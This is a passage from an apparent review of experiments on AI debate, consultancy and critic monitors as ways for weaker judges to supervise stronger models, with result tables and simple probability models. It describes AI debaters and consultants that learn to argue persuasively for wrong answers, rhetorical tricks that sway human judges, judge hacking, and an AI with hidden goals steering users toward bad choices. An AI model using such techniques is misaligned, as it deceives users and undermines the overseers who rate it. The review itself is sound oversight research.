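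This is probably because the story contains better evidence for the right answer. One of 16 attempts to defend that answer may include a decisive line from the story, while there may be no such line supporting the wrong answer. This fits Khan and colleagues' observation that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations.

Tuning had the opposite effect on consultants. It helped them argue for wrong answers more than for right ones, and the model judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so searching for persuasive arguments mainly uncovers ways to deceive. A consultant has no opponent to counteract this.

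Khan and colleagues measured accuracy only in debates between copies of the same model, tuned in the same way, so their result does not show what happens when the wrong side is the better debater. According to the formula, if the right side had a 200-point advantage and the wrong side alone gained 200 points, the judge's accuracy would fall to 50%.

The trend also rests on model judges, since the main trial with people used only the debaters tuned with best-of-16. It held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, so it did not depend on tuning the arguments to one judge. Kenton and colleagues, again with model judges, found a smaller gain from stronger debaters on a wider range of tasks and little effect from best-of-*N*. All these debaters had already received training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

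### Is assigned consultancy a fair comparison?

An AI consultant is less useful when it must defend the wrong answer half the time than when it can choose which answer to defend. If an AI knows the right answer to 90% of the questions, a judge who believes whatever it argues will be right 50% of the time when researchers assign its answers at random, but 90% of the time when it defends the answer it thinks is right. Fabien Roger (2024) therefore argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy, where the AI chooses its answer.

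Roger's version adds training, in which the AI's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the AI's chosen answer. After training, the user accepts whichever answer the AI chooses. If the right answer is easier to defend and the AI can predict this, even an AI inclined to mislead the user gets a higher reward by choosing the right answer.

Roger also described cases in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the judge's reactions are erratic. In an invented example, arguments for the right answer score 52 out of 100 for persuasiveness on average and arguments for the wrong answer score 50, but each score varies by about 20 points in ways that the AI cannot predict. In a debate, the right side scores higher only about 53% of the time. An open consultant that knows the averages always chooses the right answer, because it is more persuasive on average. In another case, a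 mathematical question requires a long calculation. An open consultant can calculate first and then choose an answer, but a debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do a calculation that may go against it.

Julian Michael, first author on the study with human debaters, replied that the even split was meant for measurement, and that nobody would want such a consultant in practice. If an AI is usually right, a judge can score well by deferring to it, which hides the differences between methods of supervision. Starting from 50% shows how much the judge learns from the procedure. Michael added that debaters trained to win would also learn to choose their answers, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate.

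Roger accepted much of this. He answered that assigned consultancy is useful to researchers studying how debate works, but that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

Akbir Khan objected to the idea that an argument has a fixed degree of persuasiveness. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept a proof that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another occasion, a proof that it is irrational. The judge has a better chance of telling which is wrong after seeing both together, with each side attacking the other. If wrong answers are sometimes easier to defend when nobody replies, a scheming AI that can choose its answer will pick the wrong one every time, and open consultancy, which gives it that choice, will do worse than consultancy where the answer is assigned. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better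 for very capable AIs, and said that only experiments could show which tasks this matters for.

Roger gave a 70% probability that trained open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate, but their results do not settle this because they did not train their AIs to choose persuasive answers. Their model judges were just as convinced by a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right one. The judges were slightly less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy when the AI had chosen the right answer, and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. So which procedure is more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right, as with the assisted raters in the previous section.

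Letting the judge hear a consultant for each answer also makes the comparison fairer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a model judged QuALITY questions under several procedures. In one of them, "double consultancy", the judge read a separate case for each answer, and neither consultant replied to the other.

| Accuracy of model judge | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
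|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides. On the harder ones, hearing both sides accounted for 5.3 of the nine points, and the debate itself for the other 3.7.

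## Does debate help when the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal?

Debate is less reliable when the debaters have no hidden text to quote from. In the widest test, by Kenton and colleagues, most model judges did no better after a debate than when they answered on their own. In two experiments with human judges, the judges became about 7 percentage points more accurate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and 16 points more accurate on unfamiliar science. Luck probably inflated the second figure. In both experiments, the debaters still told the judges facts they didn't know.

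Most rating work is closer to this case than to the hidden-story experiments. A rater usually has the whole answer, such as a complete program or a finished proof, so a debater can't help by finding a missing passage. The rater may lack the skill to follow a step, the time to check it, or the willingness to give up a belief that the answer supports. Kenton and colleagues tested judges who lacked skill, and two later experiments tested people who started out with false beliefs.

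### Model judges on mathematics, code and logic

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-choice questions. In six of the sets, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These covered school mathematics with answers written as code, logic puzzles, general exam questions, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, and questions about images. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, and all the judges were models.

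| Model judge | Debate compared with answering alone (five text-only sets) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference either. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two judges in the middle of the table. They think Gemma was too weak to benefit much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so its results provide little evidence about supervising a stronger AI. One of the two middle judges showed a modest gain from debate, and the other's result could be chance. Elasky and colleagues, also using model judges, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from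 wrong ones.

Debate beat consultancy on all these tasks, but the baseline was assigned consultancy, which debate could beat without improving on the answers the judge would give alone.

The judges' mistakes show one reason debate helped so little. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge itself made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge failed to use the criticism. This is a problem for the hypothesis that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, because a judge who can't follow the reasoning may not be able to check the flaw. The other twelve debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side won by choosing a reading that suited its answer.

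Human judges might do better than models, but they were not tested on these questions. Developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unlike most of that training. When the model judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, its accuracy stayed the same or fell, perhaps because it then ignored the better reasoning in the debate.

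### When the AI picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues studied open debate by selecting the relevant debates from those they already had. The model's own answer was right on 84% of the text questions with no hidden evidence and on 71% of the image questions.

On questions with no hidden evidence, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate. Because the AI was usually right, small losses in judge accuracy when it was right could outweigh large gains when it was wrong. For example, if adding an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and raises it by 25 when the AI is wrong, and the AI is right 84% of the time, the net effect is 0.16 × 25 − 0.84 × 5 = −0.2 points.

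Open debate could still produce a better training signal than open consultancy. In open consultancy, the AI convinced the model judges as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so training on their verdicts would give it no reason to prefer right answers. In the invented example, adding an opponent makes a right answer 20 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one, even though the judge's overall accuracy hardly changes.

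### People with settled beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who may not want to change their minds. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges gave verdicts before and after three rounds of questioning either one consultant or two debaters, all played by GPT-4o.

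| Accuracy of human judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped sceptics about as much as people with mainstream views, with both groups gaining 7 points. This finding is more useful than the one they emphasize, that debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group and only 5 for sceptics. The leads differed because consultancy made the mainstream group worse and the sceptics better, and a test of whether debate's advantage depended on people's beliefs was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

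Consultants often changed people's minds, both toward the right verdict and away from it. People whose first verdict was wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and people whose first verdict was right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Combined, the published figures imply that people ended up right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the right verdict and 37% of sessions where the consultant argued against it.

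If a single adviser is right with probability *a*, and people respond to it as they did to these consultants, these figures suggest that their accuracy will be 0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*). This matches debate's 70% when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. An AI that chose its own side would probably be right more often than that on many topics, so debate's 10-point lead over assigned consultancy doesn't show that it beats ordinary AI advice.

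Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Even after a debate, people scored only slightly better than if they had always said 50%.

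Two features of the experiment favoured debate. All 68 participants took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges started with about the same accuracy as before, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they had more practice at questioning an AI and may have been better at it.

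The debaters and consultants could also cite web pages that the judges were not given. The researchers easily found pages supporting the true version of each claim but often had to search unreliable sites for pages supporting the false one. The honest side therefore had better material, much as it did in the hidden-story experiments.

### Debates on unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study in which the debaters received no documents. The 507 human participants judged statements about ten developments that most people know little about, including mirror molecules, exascale computers and the printing of human organs. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

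Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the false claim. Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, the choice was between the United States banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the United States funding exploratory research but giving up when the idea proved unworkable. After choosing, they either read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy as a consultant, and then answered again.

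| What human judges did between the two answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate (main result) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). In that group, people who held the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those who held the true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Debate therefore helped people with the false belief more, but they still got more than half the questions wrong.

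Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without raising their accuracy. Of the 80 people, 16 switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 18 did the reverse. Debate raised confidence by less, from 58 to 68. After reading a debate, people who gave a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers, but only 28% of answers were that confident.

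People could learn from the debates even without hidden documents. In the supersonic example, the honest debater named Concorde, said that it entered commercial service in 1976, and cited the American ban of 1973. The opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A reader who vaguely remembers Concorde can settle this dispute without expertise. But no software checked the debaters' facts, so a reader who had never heard of Concorde had to decide whom to believe.

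Carro and colleagues may have made the honest side's job easier by requiring each debater to keep to the general claim on its side. The dishonest debater in this debate therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A debater free to choose its tactics could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the details of American policy, which readers would have found harder to check.

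### Could the gain be luck?

A group that scores unusually low on a first test tends to score closer to average on a second, even if nothing useful happened in between. The group of 92 behind the main result is an obvious candidate for this effect, called regression to the mean, because it started at 41.3% while the other groups started at 50–52%. If everyone in it had guessed the second time, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The final 57.6% has a margin of error from roughly 47% to 68%, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The study also had no group that answered twice with nothing to read in between.

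Still, random changes of mind are a poor explanation for most of the gain. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one (11%). If the same 23 switches had been spread randomly across the group, about 13 or 14 would have been corrections and 9 or 10 new mistakes. Accuracy would have risen by about 4 points instead of 16.

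Combining the three groups that answered the same question before and after reading a debate gives a fairer estimate of the effect than the 16-point gain in one of them. Accuracy among these 324 people rose 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. They started close to 50%, so regression towards 50% can't account for the rise. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times, although that calculation treats the participants as independent and many read debates on the same topics. Only the 16-point gain was significant by itself. The other two groups gained 11 and 4 points.

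The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance with groups of this size. The gains in accuracy favour debate more clearly, but partly because the debate group started ten points lower.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions, but their result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer. One group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly above chance. The margin of error on the difference from the main group runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

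### Voting helped more than discussion

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and took a majority vote in each group. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in the human experiments. But after the debate, weighting made the vote correct in only two more groups. The votes also came from the same people whose individual answers produced the earlier results, so they are not separate evidence that debate works.

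The gain from voting is about what simple probability predicts. If three people are each right with probability *p* and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

At the combined accuracy of 58.6%, a majority vote of three independent panel members would be right 63% of the time. Voting amplifies the members' tendency to be right or wrong, so it improves on individual judgement only when each member's chance of being right, *p*, is above 50%. When most of a panel starts with the same false belief, voting can lower accuracy. In panels where at least two of the three members had started with the false general belief, even the confidence-weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

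Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups of people talked in a chat room for 3–10 minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person exchanged views with two models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose by about five points in both conditions. On this evidence, a company that can afford three raters per answer would do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them discuss the answer.

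### Why model judges are poor stand-ins for people

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges, most of which knew many of the answers already.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
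| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why people gained and most of the stronger models did not, and why model judges gained so much when Khan and colleagues hid the story from them. If so, debaters helped people with science questions and hidden stories in a similar way, by giving them facts they needed.

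The small models also tended to favour whichever side they read first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first, but only 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Much of their apparent loss from debate therefore came from this bias. The researchers found no clear effect of order in Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers also instructed models to imitate people with false beliefs. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. People who really held false beliefs improved by 24 points in the main experiment. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

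Panels of model judges also behaved differently from panels of people. Discussing a debate didn't improve the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but it raised the accuracy of panels that mixed five models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The instructions for the mixed panels also gave the judges varied personal backgrounds, so it's unclear which kind of variety mattered. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, which removes most of the benefit of asking several.

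Rahman and colleagues viewed model judges more favourably. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates, almost the same as people's 70.1%. When the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs, it reached 78.5% if the debaters knew them too and 77.3% if they didn't. The researchers tested only model judges on climate claims. There, too, a consultant arguing for the wrong side sharply reduced the models' accuracy, and debate gave steadier results.

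GPT-4o was as accurate as the human judges, but it often made different mistakes. Without an assigned background, it agreed with the human judge's verdict in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and whose errors were unrelated would agree in about 58%. GPT-4o's verdicts were therefore useful for roughly estimating how often people would be fooled, but much less useful for predicting which arguments would fool them. A developer who wants to know whether a particular kind of misleading argument works on human raters still has to test it on them.

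### What debate was compared with

The three studies look more contradictory than they are because they measured debate against different things.

| Study | Who judged | Comparison | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | The same model answering alone | Small, none or negative |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | Assigned consultancy | Clear on text questions |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Their own first answer | 7 points |
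| Rahman and colleagues | People | Assigned consultancy, earlier and with a wider group | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Their own first answer | 16 points, or 10 with similar groups combined |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Assigned consultancy, with different people | 9 points, could be chance |

Debate helped people in both human studies, compared with answering unaided, but made little difference to most models. In every study, the comparison with assigned consultancy makes debate look better than it is, for the reasons given earlier. None of the three studies compared people who read a debate with people who read a neutral summary of the same facts, which would show whether the exchange of arguments helps or people only need the information. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from a one-turn debate, which hints that arguments alone may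 not be enough.

On the science questions, people were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, while the five commercial models in the table above were right 85–93% of the time before any debate. A person who wanted the right answer to questions like these would do far better to accept a model's answer. A less accurate human judge can still catch some of the model's errors, but neither human study reported how often judges did so when the AI had chosen its own answer.

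## Does help survive when the wrong side argues more persuasively?

A critic or an opposing debater can still help judges when the wrong side argues better, but nobody knows how much better the wrong side can argue before that help fails. In a study of AI debates with human judges, misleading rhetoric moved verdicts about nine percentage points towards the side that used it. In another experiment, a weaker AI adviser protected people from a more capable AI that was trying to steer them. No published experiment with human judges seems to have varied the skill of the two sides separately. Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments with AI judges.

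### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

An AI can be stronger in three ways than the people who check it. Suppose an AI recommends a drug for a patient with kidney disease and cites a trial that excluded such patients.

- The AI may know more than the judge. The human rater has never read the trial, but the critic has and can point out the exclusion. Researchers designed critiques and debate for this case.
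- The AI may know more than the critic. A critic that hasn't read the trial either can't name the flaw, however well it argues.
- The AI may persuade better than the critic. The critic names the exclusion, but the AI replies so smoothly that the rater dismisses the objection.

A model can be more persuasive than its critic without knowing more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained Llama-8B, a small open model, using a reward model that predicted which messages would persuade people. Llama-8B became at least as persuasive on political issues as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. A human critic may be much less persuasive than the model, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuades elite human debaters in conversation.

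Most debate experiments, including the main tests by Khan and colleagues, say little about a persuasion gap because the two debaters are equally matched.

### A simple model of truth against skill

The chess-rating formula from the hidden-story experiments gives a rough picture of what an unequal debate might look like. Let *T* be the truth advantage, the number of rating points a debater gains from defending the right answer, and let *S* be the wrong side's lead in skill. Then

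probability that the honest side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *T*)/400))

If arguing for the truth were worth 150 points of skill, the honest side would win about 70% of debates against an equally skilled opponent, 50% against one 150 points stronger, and 30% against one 300 points stronger.

Raters usually face a slightly different situation, in which the evaluated model defends all its answers, right and wrong, and the critic attacks them all. If the model argues more skillfully than the critic, that skill helps its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

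| Evaluated model's lead over the critic | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy if half the answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 150 points | 85% | 50% | 67% |
| 300 points | 93% | 70% | 61% |

A lead of 150 points lowers the judge's accuracy by only three percentage points but raises the false positive rate from 30% to 50%. An experiment that reported only accuracy could miss most of the harm.

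The truth advantage varies widely between tasks. Applying the formula in reverse to human judges' accuracy with matched AI debaters implies an advantage of about 350 points in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates (88% accuracy), 150 in the COVID-19 debates (70%) and 50 in the main science debates of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (57.6%). These figures are only a rough guide to what the arguments contributed, because they also reflect what the judges already knew.

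The model also uses a fixed truth advantage, but in practice the advantage varies. If the critic can produce an input that crashes a program, and the judge can run the program on that input, the advantage is so large that persuasive skill hardly matters. Most of the advantage disappears when the critic doesn't know what the flaw is, and the outcome then depends mainly on persuasive skill.

Khan and colleagues' tournament between unequal debaters shows that a more skilled debater can win while defending the wrong answer, at least when the judge is a model. Claude 2.1, which revised its arguments in response to critiques, beat an untuned GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of the debates that GPT-4-Turbo judged. Each debater defended the right answer half the time, so even if Claude won every debate in which it was right, it must have won at least 73% of those in which it was wrong (2 × 86.5 − 100). GPT-4-Turbo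 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo 81.9% of the time, so it must have won at least 64% of the debates in which it was wrong. Weaker debaters also tended to use more fake quotations, so part of the gap came from skill at finding evidence rather than from rhetoric.

Ratings from model judges may not apply to people. Khan and colleagues also had human judges read debates between two copies of Claude 2.1 and between two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The human judges' results were very similar for the two models, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart as debaters. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models differ in what persuades them.

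### Misleading rhetoric on one side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave only one side of each debate a rhetorical boost. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side presented selected facts, made its accusation, then rebutted the other. The human judges had not read the story, and the debaters were told not to invent facts.

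For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, which gave 68 in all. They altered either the honest or the dishonest side in one of four ways:

- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive;
- verbosity, which makes the argument longer and adds a further supporting reason;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
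- jargon, which adds technical or legal language without adding substance.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The first speaker won over 67% of participants when the first speaker's arguments were manipulated, and 50% when the second speaker's were. The researchers estimated the shift towards the manipulated side as about half of that difference, or 8.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2.

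The estimates for the individual techniques were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study had too few people per technique to show whether one works better than another. The figure for verbosity is also hard to interpret because the longer arguments contained an extra reason.

In an otherwise even contest, a shift of 8.6 percentage points corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. In the simple model, giving the wrong side that lead would cut a judge's accuracy from 70% to about 63%. The loss is modest, but it comes from a single technique, and a capable persuader could combine several.

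The way the researchers selected the altered debates probably made the manipulations look more powerful than they would be in an ordinary debate. They tried each altered debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The result therefore describes rhetoric chosen because it had already swayed a model judge. It is still relevant to training, which also selects whatever wins, a problem known as judge hacking.

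The second feature, which matters more, is that the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were in the ordinary debate. The opponent was still answering the original argument and could not expose the new fallacy or object to the jargon. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can sway people even when the other side can respond, but the opponent in their study could not respond to the rhetoric.

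The debates also gave the honest side almost no advantage to begin with, so even a small influence can decide the verdict. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of about 52%. This was partly by design, since the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom most readers of the story had thought guilty as the rival.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so one pair of stories may have been easier.

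Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection. Only 88 people (30%) correctly identified the manipulated side, and they had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. Prompting judges to focus on physical evidence might therefore help, but nobody has yet tested this in these debates.

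### How much does being right help?

Experiments with a single persuader suggest that arguing for the truth can give little advantage when nobody argues back. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, which people in a preliminary test answered correctly only 47% of the time. Participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, and then answered those five again. Across four experiments, arguing for the truth helped persuaders only when participants had been very confident of their first answer.

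People learned to distrust a bad adviser when they saw the right answer after each conversation. An AI that had always been wrong then persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, which raters seldom get, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%.

Jones and colleagues show that the honest side can't count on the truth sounding better by itself. This doesn't contradict debate's central hypothesis, which is about whether an opponent can expose a lie. People also relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% compared with 65%), which would put a human critic at a disadvantage against an AI.

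Some of the advantage of arguing for the correct answer may come from the debater believing it rather than from it being true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive on subjective questions when they defended the position they already held. If the same applies to factual questions, a model that believes a wrong answer would also be more persuasive when defending it.

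Model judges sometimes find wrong answers more persuasive than right ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, panels of copies of one model discussed a debate before deciding. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority was more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

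### A weaker adviser against a stronger persuader

A critic can be useful without winning an argument. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", an AI that reads a person's conversation with another AI and privately warns the person about manipulation. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the persuader was the more capable Gemini 3 Flash.

The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business strategy to present, and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with high fees. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

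The reduction was between 38 and 45 points for files, investments and business strategy. For hiring it was 19 points and not statistically significant. When the AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, for example, it too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user.

Whether the warden is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI tries to mislead. If both kinds of bad decision are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative, because 0.2 × 35.0 roughly equals 0.8 × 8.6. Where manipulation is rare, the warden would do more harm than good through false alarms, unless the bad decisions it prevents are much worse than those it causes.

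These results are encouraging for critique assistance because the warden helped even though it was the weaker model. But the persuader never saw the warnings, so it could not answer them as it could have in a debate. The warden's task was also easier than finding a subtle error. It only had to recognize that the persuader was pushing the user, and the facts needed for a good decision were often on the screen.

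Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations with models in place of people. Wardens reduced the persuader's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even wardens much less capable than the persuader reduced it by about 21 percentage points on average. The simulations involved no people and the human experiment tested only one pair of models, so neither shows how people would fare as the capability gap between persuader and warden grew.

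The missing experiment would have people judge debates across the full range of matchups, from a strong debater defending the wrong answer against a weak one to the reverse. Several studies come close. Khan and colleagues gave human judges weaker debaters, but weakened both sides together. Liu and colleagues changed the style of one side, but used the same model for both. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), 13 people debated models and one another, and online participants rated how persuasive the transcripts were. But the topic was political and had no right answer to check verdicts against.

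### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the capability gap between critic and judge, using only models. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A copy of that model then acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition was open consultancy, in which the judge saw the same defence without a critic. It is called "open" because the model chose which answer to defend.

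They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing right answers with a score for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly even if most answers are right.

| Debaters and judge (all models) | Was the critic better than the judge? | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the claims: consultancy → debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
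| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 99% → 98% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 88% → 91% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Yes | 100% → 100% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | No | 82% → 31% | None detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | About equal | 67% → 53% | None detected |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, neither condition held. Five pairings are too few to show whether both conditions are necessary. The first gain in the table also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

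Debate helped mainly by getting judges to approve wrong answers less often. It cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points in the successful pairings and hardly changed how often judges rejected right answers. This is the most useful kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which a critic changed the judge's verdict. A program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. It rejected totals below *n*, but should have rejected all totals below 2*n* − 1, the smallest possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, which worked, and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and proposed a test with three nodes and a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is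 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

In one failed case, a program gave the right output for every input except zero, and the critic clearly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The critic's opponent was a copy of itself, so a correct objection can fail even when neither side is more persuasive, if the judge doesn't check it properly.

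A single critique gave almost all the benefit of a full debate. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. If this holds for human judges, a developer could leave out the evaluated model's reply, giving a more persuasive model fewer chances to talk the judge out of a sound objection. This risks leaving a correct answer undefended against a mistaken critique, though the model judges did not reject noticeably more correct answers when they saw no reply.

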